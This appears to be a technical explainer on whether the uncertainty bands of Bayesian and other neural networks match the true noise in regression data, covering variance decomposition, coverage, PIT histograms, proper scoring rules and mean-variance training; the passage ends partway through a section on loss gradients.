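# Whether neural-network uncertainty bands match the true noise in the data: Bayesian neural networks compared with other training methods

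## What does a neural network's uncertainty band claim?

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other data, such as the strength of a concrete sample from its recipe or the price of a flat from its size and street. A neural network does this through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the coefficients of those steps, called weights, until the outputs are close to the outcomes in a set of examples. The network usually outputs one number per input. An uncertainty band adds a lower and an upper limit around that number, with a stated percentage, usually 95%. Some bands forecast where the next measurement will fall. Others concern the average outcome, and these are easily mistaken for forecasts, though they can be ten times too narrow for that purpose even when calculated correctly.

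The usual starting point is the equation

y = f(x) + ε

in which x is the input, y the outcome, f(x) the average outcome at that input, and ε a random departure from the average. The spread of ε is the noise, or aleatoric uncertainty: the scatter of outcomes that remains at a given input however much data anyone collects. The simplest models assume constant (homoscedastic) noise, of the same size at every input. Goan and Fookes (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, write this assumption as a normal distribution centred on the network's output, with a single variance σ². Real noise often depends on the input (heteroscedastic noise). Villas scatter more widely in price than studio flats do, and a model of both needs a function σ²(x) in place of the single σ². In classification, where the outcome is a label, the class probability plays the part of the noise: *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient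 Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the noise variance for a class of probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at an even chance.

A forecaster is uncertain about the function f as well as the noise, because f has to be estimated from a finite set of examples and many functions fit those examples about equally well. This model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, shrinks as data accumulate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between noise and model uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would answer fifty-fifty to both, but could settle only the second question by consulting a dictionary. A single probability doesn't distinguish between these kinds of uncertainty.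 Averaging over every possible bias of a coin, from never heads to always heads, gives a 1/2 chance of heads, the same as for a coin known to be fair.

### Three bands and one identity

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights where an ordinary network has single values. After training, this distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the data and agree with the assumptions made beforehand. Each random draw from it gives a complete network. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* that the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model for given weights, represents the noise, while the posterior represents the model uncertainty.

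A chart of such a model's predictions can show three different bands. The noise band is the interval that holds 95% of the true outcomes at an input x. For normal noise, it runs from f(x) − 1.96σ(x) to f(x) + 1.96σ(x), where f(x) is the average outcome and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise. This band is a property of the process that generates the data, so it doesn't depend on the network. The credible band is the model's 95% interval for f(x), which leaves out the noise. The predictive band is the model's 95% interval for a new observation y, so it includes both the noise and the model's uncertainty about f.

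A short derivation ties the three together. Draw one network at random from the posterior and call its weights w. It gives an average outcome f(x; w) and a noise variance σ²(x; w), and a new observation under that network is f(x; w) + ε. Write m for the mean of f(x; w) across all the networks. The distance of the new observation from m is then

y − m = (f(x; w) − m) + ε

Square both sides and average, over the noise and over the networks. The cross term, 2(f(x; w) − m)ε, averages to zero, because ε has mean zero under every single network. What remains is

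Var[y] = E[σ²(x; w)] + Var[f(x; w)]

with the average E and the variance on the right-hand side running over the networks. The variance of a new observation is the average noise variance plus the variance of f across plausible networks. Probability textbooks call this the law of total variance, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits its use for this purpose to work by Depeweg and colleagues in 2018. The credible band comes from the variance of f alone, and the predictive band from the whole sum.

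The derivation works for any collection of networks that each output a mean and a variance, whether or not they are Bayesian. For an ensemble, a handful of separately trained networks, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) takes the mean of the members' variances as the noise and the variance of their means as the model uncertainty. The identity holds even if the members are not a fair sample of the functions consistent with the data. Whether they are a fair sample is a separate and harder question.

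The noise term is easy to leave out. The tutorial by Jospin and colleagues defines a stochastic network's output as the network function plus random noise, but its recipe for making predictions draws weights, runs each network and collects the outputs without adding noise. Its covariance formula for regression also measures only how far the sampled networks lie from their mean. A band drawn 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean of these outputs is therefore a credible band, even though the tutorial labels the outputs as samples of y.

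### One hundred observations

A simple example has a single input and a model with one unknown, the mean. There are 100 observations, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model is given this value, and its prior on the mean is flat. The average of 100 observations has a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so the credible band is ±1.96 × 0.02, or about ±0.039. The noise band is ±1.96 × 0.2 = ±0.392. The predictive band uses the sum of the two variances, 0.04 + 0.0004 = 0.0404. The square root of this is 0.201, so the band is ±0.394.

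| Observations | Credible band | Noise band | Predictive band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.124 | ±0.392 | ±0.411 |
| 100 | ±0.039 | ±0.392 | ±0.394 |
| 1,000 | ±0.012 | ±0.392 | ±0.392 |
| 10,000 | ±0.004 | ±0.392 | ±0.392 |

The credible band is narrower than the noise band by a factor of √n, where n is the number of observations. With 100 observations, about 15% of new measurements would fall inside the credible band; with 10,000, fewer than 2% would. A credible band can therefore match the noise band only by coincidence, at some particular amount of data, and better training only widens the gap. If a chart shows a Bayesian network's credible band as far narrower than the true noise, the difference follows from the √n factor and is not a sign of overconfidence. The predictive band is the one to compare with the noise band, since it starts out wider and narrows to match it.

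Two details of the example carry over to larger models. The first is that the half-widths do not add up, since 0.039 + 0.392 is 0.431, well above 0.394. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) notes the same thing about the prediction interval of a linear model, and ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites this as evidence that the two uncertainties do not separate. This is a weak objection to the variance identity, because the variances do add. The second detail gives the objection a sounder basis. The model's share of the variance is σ²/n, which depends on the noise, so noisier data leave more doubt about f.

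Real models also seldom have σ built in. A standard deviation estimated from 100 normal observations has a standard error of about σ/√200, or 7% of σ. The estimated noise band would then typically miss the true ±0.392 by about 0.03, more than ten times the gap between the noise band and the predictive band. With 100 observations, nearly all the difficulty of matching the noise comes from estimating σ rather than the mean.

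In a network that covers many inputs, the amount of training data relevant to a given input takes the place of n, so the credible band is wider where examples are sparse. If the examples are evenly spread and the model has the right input-dependent noise, the credible band will also be wider where the noise is larger, roughly in proportion. On a chart, it can then seem to follow the noise even though it is several times too narrow everywhere.

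### Noise given which inputs?

Suppose that readings with a standard deviation of 0.2 came from two thermometers, and nobody recorded which thermometer took which reading. Each took half the readings, one reading 0.16 too high and the other 0.16 too low, and each thermometer's own scatter has a standard deviation of 0.12. Applying the law of total variance again gives 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.04, the square of 0.2. For a model given only the readings, all of this variation is noise, and more readings will not reduce it. If the log also records which thermometer took each reading, the noise band around each thermometer's average narrows to ±0.235, even though nothing in the room has changed.

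Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw the general conclusion from a picture of two classes that overlap when the data have one feature and separate cleanly when they have two. They write that noise and model uncertainty depend on the setting, meaning the inputs, the outcomes, the class of functions and the source of the data. They add that extra features lower the noise but raise model uncertainty, because a richer model takes more data to fit. In the thermometer case, model uncertainty rises only relative to the noise. Both variances fall, but the model variance goes from a hundredth of the noise variance to a fiftieth, because each instrument now has 50 readings where the pool had 100.

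Gruber and colleagues also argue that leaving out a relevant variable generally both distorts the noise variance and biases the predictions for particular values of that variable. This happens with the unlabelled thermometers, where what looks like random scatter in the pooled readings is a steady error of 0.16 for each instrument. They therefore doubt that the two uncertainties can be cleanly separated.

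*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence on inputs to decide which data to collect next. It tests the procedure on hospital data made up of patient records, laboratory tests and microbiological cultures. When the prediction for a patient is too uncertain to accept, the procedure adds labelled cases to the training set if model uncertainty is larger than noise, and moves on to the next kind of test if noise is larger. The hypothesis is that more cases reduce model uncertainty and more kinds of measurement reduce noise.

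The thermometers also show that a model can have exactly the right variance and still give the wrong band. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that the decomposition is exact but summarises uncertainty only through second moments, which measure the size of the spread and not its shape. The pooled readings form two humps, so the normal formula's 95% band, ±0.392, holds about 97% of them. The interval that holds 95% is ±0.357.

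"The true noise" always means the noise given the recorded inputs. In a simulation, the experimenter sets both the noise and the inputs, so the phrase is unambiguous. With field data, recording another input changes the noise that the band should match.

### What the critics leave standing

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent criticism of the split between the two. It argues that researchers have used each word for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the average noise term inside a model, and the uncertainty a model would still have after infinite data. These quantities are the same in special cases but generally differ. "Epistemic" has meant uncertainty about the weights, even though very different weights can produce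 the same predictions, and also how much predictions would sharpen with more data.

They start from a decision and a loss, the penalty for getting it wrong, instead of the two words. Uncertainty is then the loss that a forecaster expects from the available action it believes is best. How much of that uncertainty is reducible also depends on the learning method and how new data will arrive.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns that last condition into a theorem with a very small example. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from input 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips independent of the hidden bit. At input 1, the outcome equals the hidden bit. A forecaster asked about input 1 is wholly uncertain, but none of that uncertainty is noise. In the variance identity, the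 noise term is zero and the variance of f is 1/4. More data from input 0 leave that variance unchanged, while one observation at input 1 reduces it to zero. Model uncertainty therefore shrinks as data accumulate only if the data bear on the input in question. They did in the 100-observation example, since every observation came from that input.

Young's second result concerns the choice of "plausible networks". In a setting where every member of an ensemble fits the training data exactly, the disagreement between members scales with the size of their random starting weights, which the engineer picks before training. So the variance of f across such an ensemble need not measure anyone's ignorance about f.

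Experiments also give reason to doubt that the two uncertainties can be separated. The ICLR Blogposts article reports a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested, so inputs that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. The benchmark used the entropy version of the split, which is standard for classification, and its results may not carry over to a regression network with separate outputs for mean and variance. But the article also quotes Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, who studied regression and found the noise estimates unreliable on inputs unlike the training data.

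Sale and colleagues (2026), cited in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), defend the split, attributing the failures to particular mathematical frameworks rather than to the distinction itself. Alamri and colleagues take a middle position. In their view, once a researcher chooses a model and a suitable loss, the uncertainty terms follow by algebra, so there is no need to argue over definitions.

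For regression under squared error, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the best prediction is the mean and its expected loss is the variance. The variance of a new observation is therefore still the measure of uncertainty, and its decomposition is still a theorem. They object to the habit of treating a term inside the model as a fact about the data.

In one of their demonstrations, the true outcomes follow an S-shaped curve, tanh(x), with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, with the correct noise level built in and only two training points, at x = −2 and x = 2. Halfway between them, at x = 0, these settings imply a predictive band of about ±1.93, while the noise band is ±0.196. The central prediction is exactly right there because the set-up is symmetrical. But the predictive band is about ten times as wide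 as the noise band, and it would stay too wide until more data arrived nearby.

The noise level can also be wrong when a network has to learn it. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the model's average noise term is the best estimate of the true dispersion, as measured by squared error, if one accepts the model's own probabilities, which are not guaranteed to be correct. They also simulated an easy case, with normally distributed outcomes, a model that included the true distribution and an exactly calculated posterior. Even then, the noise term was inaccurate at small sample sizes, though the error faded as the sample grew from 1 to 1,000. With field data, nothing guarantees that the model includes the true distribution or that the posterior is exact, so the noise term can be checked only against new outcomes.

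## How can one check whether a band matches the noise?

The surest check uses data whose noise the experimenter already knows. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the average outcome f(x) and the noise σ(x), draws outcomes from them, and trains the network on the outcomes alone. Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the test function

y = x sin x + 0.3xε₁ + 0.3ε₂

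in which ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal draws. The variances of the two noise terms add, so the true standard deviation is 0.3√(1 + x²), which rises from 0.3 at x = 0 to about 3 at x = 10. Dividing the predicted standard deviation by the true one at each input shows how well a network follows that curve. The ratios should all be near 1. An average ratio of 1 is not enough, because 0.5 at some inputs and 1.5 at others gives that too. Nor is a high correlation, which a band several times too narrow can also have.

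Checking a band against field data requires repeated outcomes at the same input. Yi and Bessa had difficulty finding suitable data, so they made their own with physics simulations of a composite material. They applied the same sequence of deformations to many random arrangements of the particles inside the material, and the stress differed from one arrangement to the next. That variation is noise for a network that receives only the deformations. They also used APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs with about 38 guesses of each person's age.

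Repeats only approximate the true noise. If the outcomes are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from K repeats has a relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 12% for 38 guesses. For the material simulations, Yi and Bessa give the number of repeats as 100 in one place and 50 in another, so the error is 7% or 10%. Even a network that predicted the noise perfectly would therefore appear to be off by around a tenth at a typical input.

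The repeats also have to vary everything the network isn't given. With the two unlabelled thermometers, repeating each reading on the same instrument would give a noise of 0.12, and a band built for the pooled noise of 0.2 would wrongly seem too wide.

### The distance between two distributions

The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions, so it also reflects differences in shape. One can estimate it by drawing equally large samples from the predicted and true distributions, sorting both, and pairing the values by rank. The average absolute gap between paired values estimates the 1-Wasserstein distance, and the square root of the average squared gap estimates the 2-Wasserstein distance.

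For two normal distributions, the second version has a simple formula. Values of the same rank share the same standard normal value z, so they lie at μ₁ + σ₁z and μ₂ + σ₂z. Squaring the gap and averaging over z removes the cross term, which leaves

W² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If the predicted mean is off by 0.03 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.24 instead of 0.20, the distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, in the units of the outcome. Yi and Bessa average this distance over the test inputs to measure how well a network estimates the noise. But the distance also includes error in the mean, so a network that estimates the noise exactly can still score badly. Reporting |σ₁ − σ₂| separately would show the error in the noise estimate alone.

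*Generative and Nonparametric Approaches for Conditional Distribution Estimation* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance as its main measure and also reports the errors in the mean and in the standard deviation separately. For the two-humped thermometer readings, the 1-Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is about 0.02, a tenth of the standard deviation. Comparing only the standard deviations would show no difference.

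Even two finite samples from the same distribution lie some distance apart, so a small distance is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two samples from the true distribution would be. *Evaluating Aleatoric Uncertainty via Conditional Generative Models* (2022) proposes two other measures of discrepancy that one can estimate without bias from random draws.

### Coverage and width

Ordinary datasets have one outcome per input, and nobody knows f or σ. The usual check sets some examples aside before training and counts how many of their outcomes fall inside the band:

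coverage = (number of test points with L(xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ ≤ U(xᵢ)) / n

Here L and U are the lower and upper limits and n is the number of test points. A 95% band should have a coverage near 0.95. A band that is infinitely wide at 95% of inputs and empty at the rest also has a coverage of 0.95, so researchers also report the average width, which is the mean of U − L. Ries, Adams and colleagues, in *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models*, rate a method highest if its intervals are as narrow as possible while their coverage matches the stated percentage.

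A band can have the right overall coverage without matching the noise. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.3 on the other half, and the network predicts the average exactly. The true 95% noise band is ±0.196 in the quiet half and ±0.588 in the noisy half. A constant band of ±0.494 extends 4.9 standard deviations either way in the quiet half and 1.65 in the noisy half, so it covers nearly 100% of the data in the quiet half and 90% in the noisy half, or 95% overall. It passes the coverage test even though it is 2.5 times as wide as it should be in the quiet half and 16% too narrow in the noisy half.

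| Band (quiet half / noisy half) | Coverage, quiet half | Coverage, noisy half | Coverage, overall | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True noise band: ±0.196 / ±0.588 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.784 | 0.94 |
| Constant: ±0.494 / ±0.494 | ~100% | 90% | 95% | 0.988 | 1.24 |
| Narrowest with 95% overall: ±0.230 / ±0.528 | 98% | 92% | 95% | 0.758 | 0.96 |

The constant band does score worse on width, but the narrowest band with the right overall coverage isn't the true noise band. At the edges of the true band, outcomes are three times as dense in the quiet half as in the noisy half, so widening the band slightly in the quiet half and narrowing it by the same amount in the noisy half increases overall coverage. Choosing the narrowest band therefore gives the one in the last row, which is 3% narrower than the true band on average, but too wide in the quiet half and too narrow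 in the noisy half.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, propose an interval score that avoids this. The score is the band's width plus a penalty for each miss, and lower is better. For a 95% band, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer limit. Raising the upper limit by a small amount d adds d to the width at every point and subtracts 40d from the penalty whenever the outcome lies above the limit. These changes balance when 1 outcome in 40, or 2.5%, lies above it. The same holds for the lower limit, and at every input separately, so the true noise band has the best expected score.

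### Looking inside the average

Counting coverage separately in the two halves shows that both of the wrong bands are wrong. Field data doesn't come with labelled halves, so the analyst has to sort the test points by something such as an input (a flat's floor area, for example) or the predicted width. Sorting by width reveals the problem with the last band in the table, because its narrow intervals cover 98% and its wide ones 92%. A constant band has only one width, so the analyst can instead group the points by the widths from a second network with input-dependent noise, then count the constant band's coverage in each group. Sorting by the outcomes themselves doesn't work, because even a perfect band misses the most extreme ones.

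Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, show that the problem also arises in more realistic data. They train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on Boston house prices and declare its predictions to be the true function. A second forest, trained on the squared errors of the first, becomes the true noise variance. They then keep the real inputs and simulate new prices, 100 times over. Because they know the truth, they don't need to count hits at each input. The exact coverage of a band from L to U is

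Φ((U − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((L − f(x))/σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. They average this over the simulated datasets. With 80% bands, overall coverage was a little high but close to 80% in most simulations, while at almost every individual input the bands were either too wide or too narrow. The simulated noise is normal by construction, which favours methods that assume normal noise, so real prices could be harder.

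Overall coverage can rank two methods in the wrong order. In a one-input simulation with a noise of 0.1 + x², Sluijterman and colleagues compared the bootstrap, which trains networks on resampled data, with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. Both methods assume constant noise. For 90% bands, average coverage was 86% for the bootstrap and 83% for dropout, so the bootstrap looked better. But coverage at each input typically missed 90% by about 10 percentage points for the bootstrap and 7 for dropout (average squared gaps of 0.011 and 0.005).

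Good coverage may also result from tuning. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that dropout has the noise variance as an adjustable setting, so an engineer can reach almost any coverage on data that resemble the training set. On the benchmarks where the noise is unknown, Yi and Bessa rescale every network's total variance until 95% of a validation set falls inside the band. After this rescaling, test coverage near 95% mostly confirms that the test data resemble the validation data.

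Measured coverage also has a sampling error. If the true coverage is p and the test points are independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 95% coverage, this is 2.2 percentage points with 100 test points and 0.7 with 1,000. Many standard benchmarks are small. The yacht dataset that Sluijterman and colleagues list has 308 records, and the usual split leaves about 31 for testing, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. Researchers typically repeat the split 20 times and average the results, but the splits reuse the same records, so the standard error of the average can hardly be lower than the 1.2 points that 308 independent test points would give.

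Checking a band within groups is less reliable because each group has fewer test points. With 100 test points in the two-halves example, a correct band would contain about 47.5 of the 50 outcomes in the noisy half, give or take 1.5, and the constant band would contain about 45, which is only weak evidence of a fault. With 1,000 test points, the correct band would contain about 475 of the 500 outcomes in that half, give or take 5, and the constant band about 450, which leaves little doubt. An analyst who makes ten groups of 100 should also expect the worst group's coverage to be off by about four percentage points by chance alone.

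### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks a full predictive distribution at all percentages at once, which is useful because a model can be right at one percentage and wrong at another. The PIT value for each test point is F(y), the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the observed value y, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. If the forecasts are right, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10% point, 20% below its 20% point, and so on, so the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

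Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read a histogram of these values. A hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide on average, a U shape usually means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased. The same chart shows coverage, because with 20 bins, the middle 18 hold the outcomes inside the 90% band.

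In the two-halves example, a normal forecast with a constant standard deviation of 0.252 has the 95% band of ±0.494, which passes the coverage check. Its 50% band of ±0.170 covers 91% of the quiet half and 43% of the noisy half, or 67% overall, so the PIT histogram has a clear hump. An equal mixture of the two noise distributions, issued at every input, has the same 95% band and exactly uniform PIT values, so it passes both checks even though it is wrong at every input.

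Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, arrange such tests by strength. A uniform PIT guarantees the stated coverage for every interval between two quantiles, but they class it among the easy, weak checks. The strongest condition that refers only to forecasts and outcomes is auto-calibration, which requires that the outcomes of all cases given the same forecast follow that forecast. They describe it as very difficult, if not impossible, to check in regression. The mixture forecast satisfies even auto-calibration, because every case receives the same forecast and the pooled outcomes follow it. Matching the noise is a stronger requirement than auto-calibration, because the band must be right given the inputs.

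Bayesian networks and ensembles often supply a set of draws instead of a formula. Gneiting and colleagues note that the rank of the outcome among the draws can then replace the probability integral transform (PIT). The draws must include the noise, and there must be enough of them. If ten draws and the outcome all come from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to have any of the 11 ranks, so the range from the lowest draw to the highest contains it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time, even though the model is perfect.

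### Scores that the true distribution wins

A scoring rule turns a forecast distribution and an outcome into a single penalty. The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Under a proper rule, forecasters can't expect to lower their penalty by reporting a wider or narrower band than they believe is right.

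The log score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density. If the true density is g, a forecast f has an expected penalty that exceeds the best possible one by

∫ g(y) log(g(y)/f(y)) dy

This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because log t is never more than t − 1, the integral of g log(f/g) is at most the integral of f − g, which is zero. The excess is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when f equals g.

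The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the cumulative distribution function F:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

The term 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome is no higher than t and 0 otherwise. If G is the true cumulative distribution function, the term equals 1 with probability G(t), so the expected value of (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² is (F(t) − G(t))² + G(t)(1 − G(t)). The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero at every t only if F equals G. Gneiting and colleagues also give the CRPS as E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. This form is convenient for MCMC output, and it shows that the CRPS has the units of the outcome and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

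Gneiting and colleagues use 10,000 simulated outcomes to show why scores are needed. Each outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean μ that changes every time. The ideal forecaster uses the right distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster blends the right distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, based on a meteorologist's example, issues one of three faulty forecasts at random: half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or centred correctly with a variance of 1.69.

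| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms are practically flat, and the coverages are within a point of 90%. Both scores put the ideal forecaster first.

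The scores also distinguish the constant band from the true noise in the two-halves example. The constant band's normal forecast has an expected log score of −0.07, against −0.33 for the true noise, and a CRPS of 0.122, against 0.113. With 100 test points, the difference in log score is about five times its standard error, while overall coverage shows no difference however many points there are. Coverage has a known target, but a score has to be compared with the score of a second forecast whose noise is closer to correct. Without that comparison, a log score of −0.07 does not show that −0.33 was possible. Scores from different test sets are not comparable, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others.

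The log score and the CRPS rank the same forecast best but can rank other forecasts differently. When the noise is normal and the forecast mean is correct, a forecast standard deviation half the true size worsens the expected log score by 0.81, and one twice the true size worsens it by 0.32. The order reverses with the CRPS, which worsens by 0.046σ for the narrow forecast and 0.092σ for the wide one, where σ is the true standard deviation. So if one network's bands are too narrow and another's are too wide, the choice of score can determine which network ranks higher. The log score is also much more sensitive to outliers, because for a normal forecast its penalty grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the error.

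Both scores improve with a more accurate mean as well as more accurate noise. Sluijterman and colleagues give the original dropout paper as an example. Dropout's log scores matched or beat those of two rival methods on all ten benchmark datasets. Its mean predictions were also more accurate on nine of them, so the better scores do not prove that its bands were better.

### New observations or the true function?

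A band's coverage of new observations differs from its coverage of the true function f(x). In the earlier example of 100 observations, the credible band misses most new observations, while the predictive band almost always covers the true average, so neither band has the right coverage for the other's target. Ries and colleagues state that they do not distinguish between credible and prediction intervals, and their coverage formula for regression counts observations. Under that formula, an interval that leaves out the noise has low coverage even if it is a good interval for the average.

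Coverage of the true function is also hard to measure, even in a simulation. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line through the origin, y = ax + ε. If the interval for the slope a contains the true slope, the band for ax contains the true line at every input; otherwise, it misses the line at every input except zero. The coverage measured in a single dataset is therefore 100% or 0%, even for a method that is right in exactly 95% of datasets. Neural networks are more flexible than a line, but their errors at neighbouring inputs are still related. Simulating many datasets and computing the coverage at each input across them solves this problem.

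Predictive bands can be good even when the bands for the average, f(x), are poor. In another simulation by Sluijterman and colleagues, with 1,000 training points and a constant noise of 0.2, the bootstrap and dropout both had predictive coverage close to the target in all 100 repetitions. But their 80% intervals for f(x) contained the true value in every repetition at some inputs and in hardly any at others. The noise made up most of the predictive band, so errors in the much smaller model uncertainty had little effect on it.

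### What a single outcome cannot separate

Suppose that a trained network predicts the mean m(x) at some input, and that it is off by b(x) = m(x) − f(x). Yi and Bessa derive the expected squared error of a new outcome:

E[(y − m(x))²] = σ²(x) + b²(x)

A single outcome gives one squared error, which isn't enough to separate noise from error in the prediction. An error of 0.3 could come from noise around a correct prediction or from a wrong prediction with no noise. A larger dataset doesn't solve this if every input is different, because some function passes exactly through all the points, so the data could contain no noise. The training method in *Wasserstein Dropout* (2020) aims to match the true distribution of outcomes at each training input, but it has only one outcome per input, so it has to approximate the true mean and spread.

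Checks on the predictive distribution can't show whether a network has correctly separated noise from model uncertainty. For example, one network might attribute a standard deviation of 0.12 to noise and 0.16 to model uncertainty, while another does the reverse. Both have a total standard deviation of 0.2, so if their predictive distributions are normal with the same mean, the distributions are identical. The two networks then get the same coverage, PIT values, log score and CRPS on any test set, even though at most one of them has the noise right.

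Separating the noise from the function f requires an assumption about f, usually that it changes slowly. Outcomes at neighbouring inputs then serve as approximate repeats at the same input. If f changes by 0.01 between two neighbours and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected squared difference between their outcomes is 2 × 0.04 + 0.0001, almost all of which comes from the noise. If f can jump by 0.3 between neighbours, the expected squared difference can reach 0.08 + 0.09, with more than half coming from f.

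Repeated measurements at the same input can check the overall noise level without relying on any network's estimate of the mean. Two independent outcomes at an input x share the same f(x), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so half the squared difference has an expected value of σ²(x). A single pair gives a very rough estimate, but 200 pairs at different inputs would give the average noise variance to within about 10% if the noise is normal and roughly constant.

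## How can a network learn to output the noise level?

A network trained on squared error outputs the average outcome but not the noise level. In 1994, David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed a network with two outputs, the mean μ(x) and the noise variance σ²(x). This mean-variance network is still the usual starting point for modelling input-dependent noise. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) points out that the original design had two sub-networks that shared only the input, whereas most current versions add a second output to a single network. An exponential or similar function keeps the variance positive.

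The training data contain outcomes but no noise levels, so the network has to infer the noise from its own errors. Training minimizes the average of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

which is the log score of a normal forecast, minus a constant. The first term penalizes a large variance and the second penalizes errors that are large for the stated variance. To see where they balance, hold the mean fixed and take a group of examples at nearly the same input, which share one variance v. Let s be their average squared residual, where a residual is the gap between the outcome and the predicted mean. The group's average loss is ½ log v + s/(2v), and its derivative with respect to v is

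(v − s) / (2v²)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance v is negative when v is below the average squared residual s and positive when v is above it, so the loss is lowest when v equals s.

### Noise plus the network's own error

Where the predicted mean is off by b, the expected squared residual is σ² + b², as the previous section showed, so the variance output approaches that sum instead of the noise variance σ². If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the mean is off by 0.3, the predicted standard deviation approaches √0.13, or about 0.36, which makes the noise band 80% too wide.

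A network can learn a variance above zero even when the data have no noise. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reproduce scattering amplitudes, the calculated quantities that determine how often a particle collision has a given result. The training values came from an exact formula, and the networks learned a nonzero variance because they could not fit it perfectly. In one test, the researchers averaged more than 100 networks and trained a separate variance output on the errors of the average. Many errors were then very close to one predicted standard deviation, because the variance output had learned the size of each individual error.

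Overfitting, by contrast, makes the estimated variance too small. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, n examples and constant noise variance σ², the expected mean squared training residual is σ²(1 − p/n). With 50 coefficients and 100 examples, that is half the true variance, so a noise standard deviation of 0.2 is estimated as about 0.14. With 100 coefficients, the model fits every training outcome exactly. The residuals are then zero and the loss reduces to ½ log v, which falls without limit as the predicted variance v approaches zero. Large neural networks can also fit every training outcome exactly.

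In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks on molecular properties, photographs of faces labelled with ages, and two tabular datasets. The predicted variances shrank almost to zero and the test scores were extremely poor unless the researchers used held-out examples to correct the scale. The networks often still ranked the inputs correctly from least to most noisy, so a single scaling factor recovered much of the lost accuracy.

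### Why training can neglect the hard examples

The mean output has its own problem, which comes from the gradient of the loss:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

For one example, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to the predicted mean is μ − y. The likelihood loss divides this gradient by the variance that the network currently assigns to the example. This helps if that variance matches the true noise. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The plain average of their readings has a standard deviation of 0.158, but weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.095.

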